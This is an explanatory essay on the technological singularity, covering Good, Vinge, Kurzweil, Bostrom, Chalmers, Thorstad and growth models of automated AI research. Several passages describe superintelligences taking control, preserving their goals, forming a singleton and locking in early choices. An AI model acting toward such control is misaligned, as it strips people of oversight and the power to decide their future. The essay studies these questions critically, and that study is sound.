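# The technological singularity and the claim that superintelligences will shape the long-term future

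## What do people mean by the singularity, and what is claimed about the future?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people make technological change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and it has since spread to philosophy, economics and AI research. Most versions involve a *superintelligence*, a system that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

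Writers on the singularity make two claims that readers often conflate. The first is that AI progress will accelerate sharply once machines can do AI research. The second is that superintelligences will determine the broad course of the future, however fast or slowly they arrive. A person can accept the second claim and reject the first. Vinding does roughly this in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, arguing that AI could come to dominate gradually, over many decades or even centuries.

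The word "singularity" can mean runaway growth in machine intelligence, a limit to what people can predict, or a general acceleration of technology.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0.) Ulam gave the subject one sentence, which did not mention a date, a mechanism or intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

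The mechanism came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, leading either to utopia or to human extermination. The version usually quoted is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

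I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition such a machine would be better at it than any human, and it could produce a successor superior to itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. But the definition does not guarantee that the improvements would continue. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third much harder to design. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out premises that would fill this gap in the argument.

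Good then adds that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the passage just before it, and James Barrat complains on Gizmodo that writers almost always leave it out. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, which shows that Good wanted people to build such a machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

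The condition that the machine be docile applies to Good's remark about the last invention, not to the intelligence explosion, which a disobedient machine could also set off. The condition is also circular, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, so it must already be docile enough to give honest advice. Good did not resolve this. He remarked only that people seldom made the point outside science fiction (flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the sentence).

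Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He did not mean that intelligence would become infinite. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but suggested that if it did, specially bred human geniuses could produce the explosion instead.

### Vinge's limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted Good's runaway and concluded that it would lead to a point where "our models must be discarded". He called this point the Singularity in his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Two years later, in remarks in *Wired* archived by Elon University, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

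Vinge argues that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He reasons by analogy that minds running such experiments at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from animals. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, illustrates the same reasoning by saying that you could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move only if you played at its level.

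But a weak player who cannot predict a stronger opponent's moves can still predict, with near certainty, who will win. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who replies that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. He also quotes Ramez Naam, a software engineer, who points out that future beings would still obey physics, and that economics, game theory and evolutionary theory would still help to describe them. Vinge himself predicts a fair amount about life after the Singularity, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech. The claim that this future is totally unknowable is therefore hard to defend, but none of these objections rules out the weaker claim that people cannot foresee its details.

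### Kurzweil's accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the steep part of the curve of technological growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so technology grows roughly in proportion to what already exists. Such growth is exponential, x(t) = x₀eᵏᵗ, and Kurzweil adds that the growth rate k is itself rising. He estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. As evidence, he cites long-running trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

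An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because its value is finite at every date. Kurzweil concedes this in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but predicts that before the middle of the century growth rates will be so steep that they look "essentially vertical", at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. He expects enhanced people to have merged with the technology, so his account has no clear moment at which machines surpass humanity.

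Yudkowsky sorted discussions of the singularity into these schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong claim in each. The core claims support each other: technological change accelerates, smarter minds would make the future very strange, and smarter minds could make themselves smarter still. But the strong claims contradict each other. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the period is predictable, which Vinge denies, and that smarter designers would not change the trend, which contradicts Good's argument.

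Each idea could also be true without the others. Technology might grow exponentially for a century without any machine redesigning itself. After decades of stagnation, a single advance could produce a machine good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion. Superhuman minds might arrive slowly, for instance through generations of genetic selection, and still be incomprehensible to everyone else.

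### The forecasts so far

Good's predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine have fared worst, since all of them have passed without one. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he still suggested that one would arrive within a few decades.

Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that window remain. Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

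Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "wake up". Hardware did not level off on that schedule, although Vinding takes more recent trends in hardware and economic growth as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Good's missed predictions are a reason to doubt his estimate of how soon people could build the first machine, but they are little evidence about what would happen after someone built it.

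### Forms of superintelligence and routes to it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) credits Good as perhaps the first to state the scenario and mostly avoids the word "singularity". It distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take.

Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as one that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner has nearly two years to plan for every minute that passes outside.

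A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. An example would be a research institute made up of a million copies of one digital scientist. Bostrom notes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that an extra copy of an AI costs almost nothing apart from the hardware.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Vinge wonders whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of life. A quality superintelligence would have insights that people could not reach however much time they had.

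More of one form of superintelligence does not always make up for a lack of another. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel save only a little time, and it is unclear what ten times the quality would mean. Vinding doubts that anything could be as far above people as people are above other animals, because the step from having no symbolic language to having one, or from having no physics to having it, happens only once. He also cites Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers and computers design chips that help to design the next chips. Intel falls well short of Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence, but it is a superhuman collective that improves itself, and its growth slowed as it got larger.

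Bostrom's book describes several routes to superintelligence. Programmers could build one as software. Engineers could scan a brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer, an approach called *whole brain emulation*. Biological enhancement could raise human intelligence. A review on Fourmilab mentions one method, in which parents select the embryos with the greatest predisposition toward high intelligence. Brain–computer interfaces are another possibility, and so are networks that join people and machines into a more capable whole. Bostrom considers it at least conceivable that the internet could one day "wake up". People can work on all of these routes at once, and progress on one may help another.

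### The claim about control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with the later book, gives the main reason to think that such systems would determine the broad course of the future. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth, but humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, and every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind. If other minds became far better at inventing and theorizing, they would have the advantage that made humans dominant. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, which would make its influence last. The conclusion is older than the word "singularity". Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Turing in 1951 expecting that at some stage the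 machines would "take control".

Vinding observes that an AI's control could range from the kind of power an elected government has to power limited only by the laws of physics. The AIs might be software, brain emulations or the descendants of people who had gradually replaced parts of their own brains.

The claim covers only coarse-grained facts. A physicist gives a coarse-grained description of a gas by stating its temperature and pressure and ignoring the path of each molecule. For a civilisation, the comparable facts include whether it survives, whether life leaves Earth and how far it spreads, what its resources are used for, and who decides. The winner of an election in 2090 and the music played on a particular space station are too detailed to count. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives an example of a coarse-grained fact, which is how countries, companies or individuals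 divide the resources outside the solar system. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use are there, so their division could shape the future for a very long time.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a small accident could decide which system gains power. But the distinction lets someone accept both the claim about control and the weaker form of Vinge's limit. They may have good reason to think that superintelligences will decide how far civilisation spreads, yet have no idea what its cities will look like.

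### From automated AI research to the long-term future

Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides Vinge's argument into steps: people build computers at least as intelligent as humans, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and the world becomes unrecognisable. The table sets out a longer series of steps, from automated AI research to lasting control.

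| Step | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems can do every part of AI research as well as people, at no greater cost | No. Ordinary human-led research could reach this point |
| AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research | This is the explosion |
| AI systems become superintelligent | No. Steady improvement could also get there, only later |
| Superintelligences do most scientific research | No |
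| That research yields atom-by-atom manufacturing, mind uploading and space settlement, where physics allows | No, though forecasts of all this within a few years generally assume one |
| Superintelligences make most of the large decisions | No. People could hand decisions over gradually |
| One decision-maker stands above all others (a *singleton*) | No, but a sudden lead is one of the main arguments for expecting it |
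| Early choices become very hard to reverse (*lock-in*) | No |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three forms the explosion could take: one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and AI-driven gains in chip production. Building new factories takes much longer than training new models, so the three would move at different speeds. At the fast extreme, Bostrom thought AI might go from roughly human level to full superintelligence in days.

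If there is no intelligence explosion, the later steps can't be expected as soon, and one of the main arguments for a singleton no longer applies. The claim that superintelligences will control the future could still hold, because it requires only that they eventually exist and that being better at thinking brings power over large decisions. Vinding argues that values could also lock in under slow growth, and that efforts to shape the outcome may be more likely to succeed in that case.

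## Does it follow that smarter machines would build ever smarter machines?

Good did not show that the improvements would continue from one machine to the next. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reconstructs Good's argument from explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his label for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument runs:

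1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. AI will then lead to AI+ soon after, on the same condition.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after, again on that condition.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries unless a defeater intervenes. A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, because people may not want to build a successor or may stop others from building one. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. When he raised the idea of a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.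 The machines might also decline to build a smarter successor if they were intelligent enough to see that it was not in their interest.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is far more cautious than the takeoff of a few days that Bostrom thought possible. Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might be enough to reach AI+, but it falls well short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

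### Reaching AI+

Chalmers gives two arguments for the *equivalence premise*, the claim that human-level AI will arrive. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the argument from evolution in their commentary on the paper. Even if intelligence evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets, everyone who asked how hard it is to evolve would live on one of them, so we can infer little about the difficulty from the fact that it evolved here. In response, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in 2012 and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

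The *extension premise*, which leads from AI to AI+, depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers sees little reason to think that evolution has recently reached a ceiling, though an opponent could reply that human intelligence is at or near the maximum.

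### The proportionality thesis

The *amplification premise*, which leads from AI+ to AI++, uses Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its designers, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to theirs. If a system δ times as intelligent as its designer can always design something δ times as intelligent as itself, then AI₁ can build AI₂, AI₂ can build AI₃, and the system after n generations is δⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀. If superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, the process takes 49 generations.

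Chalmers's *proportionality thesis* is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Each row of the table starts with a 10% gain.

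| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | 2.6 times the start | about 13,800 times | none |
| Nine-tenths of the previous gain (10%, 9%, 8.1%...) | 1.9 times | 2.65 times | 2.65 times |
| 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%...) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | none |
| Half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

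The last row is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, in which the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Progress can also have a limit when the gains shrink more slowly. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the machines never reach three times the starting level. Even progress with no upper limit can be too slow to be useful. In the third row, a hundredfold improvement would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

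The percentages also assume a scale for intelligence. Chalmers notes that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restates it without the word "intelligence". He considers any capacity G, such as programming ability, and defines G′(x) as the highest level of G that system x can build into another system. G amplifies itself if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if from then on G′ rises at least in proportion to G. An explosion in G matters only if it also increases other capacities that people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness.

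His evidence for proportionality is thin. He says that small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, citing Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and nobody has shown that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

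A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences made a similar point with a parody. A superteacher would teach better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", but nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Chalmers accepts both points and says that a defender of Good has to explain why designing AI is different. One possible difference is that a designer of machines can replace the system that learns, as well as change how it is taught.

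Self-improvement also requires a way to tell which changes are improvements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can generate endless candidate successors without a standard for choosing among them. For a narrow skill, an outside check such as a formal proof can provide one. Broad self-improvement is harder because the system may also have to improve its own evaluator, and it could then mistake agreement with itself for being right.

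None of the twenty-six commentaries on Chalmers's paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which disappointed him. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close when he pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each step to be at least a fixed size. This is correct, but an opponent can instead deny that a next machine that much better will always be possible.

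### Doubts about sustained growth

In his paper, Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim about growth. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate.

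Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce a singularity. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most models therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. As a warning, Thorstad cites world population, which fitted such a curve for much of the twentieth century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which population became infinite in 2026. Their title gave the date as Friday, 13 November. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection in which population levels off at around 11 billion.

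He gives five reasons to expect something similar for machine intelligence:

- Sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once someone has caught the easy ones. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one.
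- Bottlenecks hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster.
- Physical limits and costs get in the way. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

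Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponentially more computing power produced roughly linear gains. For chess and Go, this result depends on measuring playing strength by Elo rating, the usual measure, which is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure on which performance grows exponentially, but adds that they would also have to show that it tracks the ability to design better machines.

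The point that ideas get harder to find is stronger, because it concerns the problems rather than the researchers. An AI might remember more than any human scientist, but it would have the same ideas left to find. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a large one over many cycles, as the second row of the table shows.

He then turns to Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

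rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance is constant and the machine's contribution to the effort is proportional to its intelligence I, then dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance also falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt = cI², and a machine with starting intelligence I₀ reaches I₀/(1 − cI₀t) at time t, which becomes infinite at t = 1/(cI₀). In Bostrom's fuller version, which adds a constant effort from human designers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

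The argument depends on recalcitrance falling. Bostrom supports this with Moore's law, reasoning that if capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each unit of progress must have required less effort than the last. Thorstad disputes both premises in the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Intelligence did not double whenever hardware did, and effort was far from constant. By 2014 each doubling of hardware took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971, which implies that recalcitrance rose.

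Thorstad is also unconvinced by Bostrom's other reasons. Engineers could speed up the first brain emulations, run AI on more hardware, or feed it the whole Library of Congress, but none of this obviously leads to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight could be enough, or that machines might improve quickly once their general reasoning was good enough to apply to improving themselves. Thorstad replies that Bostrom here restates the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

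I think the criticism of Bostrom's use of Moore's law succeeds.

But the same figures also support a reply to Thorstad. Chip designers kept Moore's law going for decades by adding researchers faster than the problems got harder. If AI systems did the research, each advance could supply more researchers, and growing difficulty would stop the acceleration only if it outpaced that supply. Thorstad is also more cautious in the published paper than in the draft. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 abstract and "undersupported" in the 2024 abstract.

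### One machine or many contributors

Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad mostly treat intelligence as something a single machine has. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disagreed in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a mind works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would do little that we would call intelligent, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. Most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that earlier generations left behind. No individual human has designed an intelligence greater than their own, so Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to do it gradually. He added that science already improves its own tools, but its progress looks roughly linear despite exponential growth in the number of researchers.

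Chalmers had answered part of this in 2012, in reply to a similar objection from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. He argued that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This answers the claim that a machine would lack something essential, but not Chollet's claim about pace, because a machine that depends on the rest of civilisation for experiments and tools may have to wait for them.

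Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over much the same issue in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let one system, built by a small team, improve itself until it outstripped the rest of the world. His main analogy was human evolution. The brains of humans and chimpanzees have much the same basic design, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, so modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson thought that useful intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, which many people and firms discover and then trade or copy. He expected AI to bring much faster growth spread across the economy, as happened after the arrival of farming and industry.

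One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group helped invent the computer mouse and much of modern office computing, but it did not take over the industry. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was not recursive enough, because the tools helped with only a small part of the work, while the researchers' brains, which did the rest, stayed the same. His reply fits his definition of recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that this definition requires a system to get better at improving, not merely at its tasks.

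The Engelbart case supports Hanson on what happens when people improve their tools. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could do every part of the research, because no unchanged human brain would then be involved. Yudkowsky's evolutionary analogy suggests that small changes in a brain can produce large gains, but natural selection designed those brains and did not get smarter as they did. So the analogy does not test whether better designers make proportionately better designers.

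In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more rigorous by framing it as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its extra ability to make further improvements. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission triggers more than one further fission on average and dies out if it triggers fewer. He argued that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns, but he treated the overall question as open and in need of better models.

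The same disagreement has returned over copies of AI researchers. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the hypothesis with a model in which doubling the computing power available for AI researchers roughly doubles the research effort. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that two copies of one system are not like two different scientists, who bring different training and ideas. The reply used the example of a talented engineer called Ava, whose copies would start out identical but could retrain and work on separate problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring ordinary engineers has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter granted that a few Avas would add up well, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas, on which neither side had data, would share all her blind spots.

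### Speed without better ideas

Copying an AI adds researchers, and faster hardware gives them more time to think. Neither automatically makes a machine more intelligent, but extra thinking time can produce an explosion of its own, at least in theory. Suppose that computer designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years, by which time the machines would have gone through infinitely many generations. Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, published a version of this argument in 1985.

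*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states that, when growth comes in discrete generations, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Solomonoff's series meets the first condition, since its generations add up to four years. But if the quality of the machines' thinking rose by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, it would be only 21% better after infinitely many generations. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, though Chalmers thinks they leave room for machines far beyond human ability.

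In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked whether an increase in speed alone would count as an explosion. He imagined a virtual society running on a computer. If the computer ran everything in that society twice as fast, the inhabitants would notice no change among themselves, because their clocks and conversations would speed up together, but they would see the outside world slow down. Outsiders would see events in the society speed up until they could no longer follow them. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are different things, and that it is not obvious who could observe either.

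Chalmers doubted that the speed-up would be so uniform, since the inhabitants could compare themselves with slower processes in the outside world. He also thought that speed could matter almost as much as intelligence. A being that did in one second what hundreds of the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond any human, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts. Machines that stopped getting smarter might still get faster and more numerous, which weakens the objection from diminishing returns. They would still have to wait for experiments and factories, which do not speed up because a program thinks faster.

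### What the logic leaves open

An intelligence explosion could also matter without meeting Thorstad's definition. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Even in the second row of the table, where progress eventually stops, systems end up 2.65 times as capable as the first. Most people would probably consider that a large gain if the first system matched the best human researchers and the improvement took no more than a year.

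Thorstad's argument is stronger against forecasts of infinite or near-infinite growth within months than against Chalmers's conclusion, which allows decades for each step after human-level AI and needs growth to last only until the machines are superintelligent. Chalmers's induction is valid, but its key premise is an empirical claim about how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one, and neither Turing's example nor the history of drug research measures that. Research is still needed on whether the returns to AI research fall more slowly than automated research effort grows.

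## When would progress speed itself up, and when would it fade?

After full automation, AI progress would speed up only if the supply of AI researchers grew faster than the difficulty of the research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show the boundary between progress that speeds up and progress that fades. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

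If the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half. If the work keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start. The boundary between speeding up and fading is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, because twice as many researchers then finish it in the same time.

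### The Jones growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed a general version of this race in 1995, to describe technological progress in whole economies. Applied to AI software, his equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power (*compute*). L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers get only 1.6 times as much done. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). So if β = 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate.

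With human researchers, progress therefore slows unless the workforce keeps growing. After full automation, progress enlarges the workforce, because a company with fixed compute C can run a number of AI researchers proportional to C × A. Substituting L = C × A into the equation gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is less than β. Researchers usually express this through the ratio r = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

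Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. The doubling times add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into that period unless a ceiling stopped them. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

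| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 3.6 years | 10 years | 136 years |

With an r of 1.4, the first thousandfold gain arrives only about two years sooner than it would under steady growth. Most of the difference comes later, if the process lasts that long.

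The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, but r is only their ratio. If both exponents were half as large as in the first column, r would still be 1.4, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, and the whole series would take seven and a half years instead of just under four.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects efficiency to become infinite. The curve could still fit well over many doublings before some limit takes over. He also shows that growth can accelerate forever while staying finite at every date. This would happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned from each other. The equation would then be dA/dt = kA log A.

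In the model, AI researchers become more numerous but need not become smarter, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate it from the history of human research. When efficiency grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

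*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Thorstad takes from their work the figure that each doubling of chip density required about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

That figure implies a high r, even though it looks like evidence against an intelligence explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of around 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be somewhat too high. These estimates are also based on all research spending, including equipment, and r would be lower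 for labour alone, which is what AI would supply.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI made estimates for software. Forethought reports their central values as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and 0.8 for computer chess. The 5th to 95th percentile range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. Chess is the only area with a central value below 1, and it has much better data on progress than most areas of AI because chess programs have had ratings for decades.

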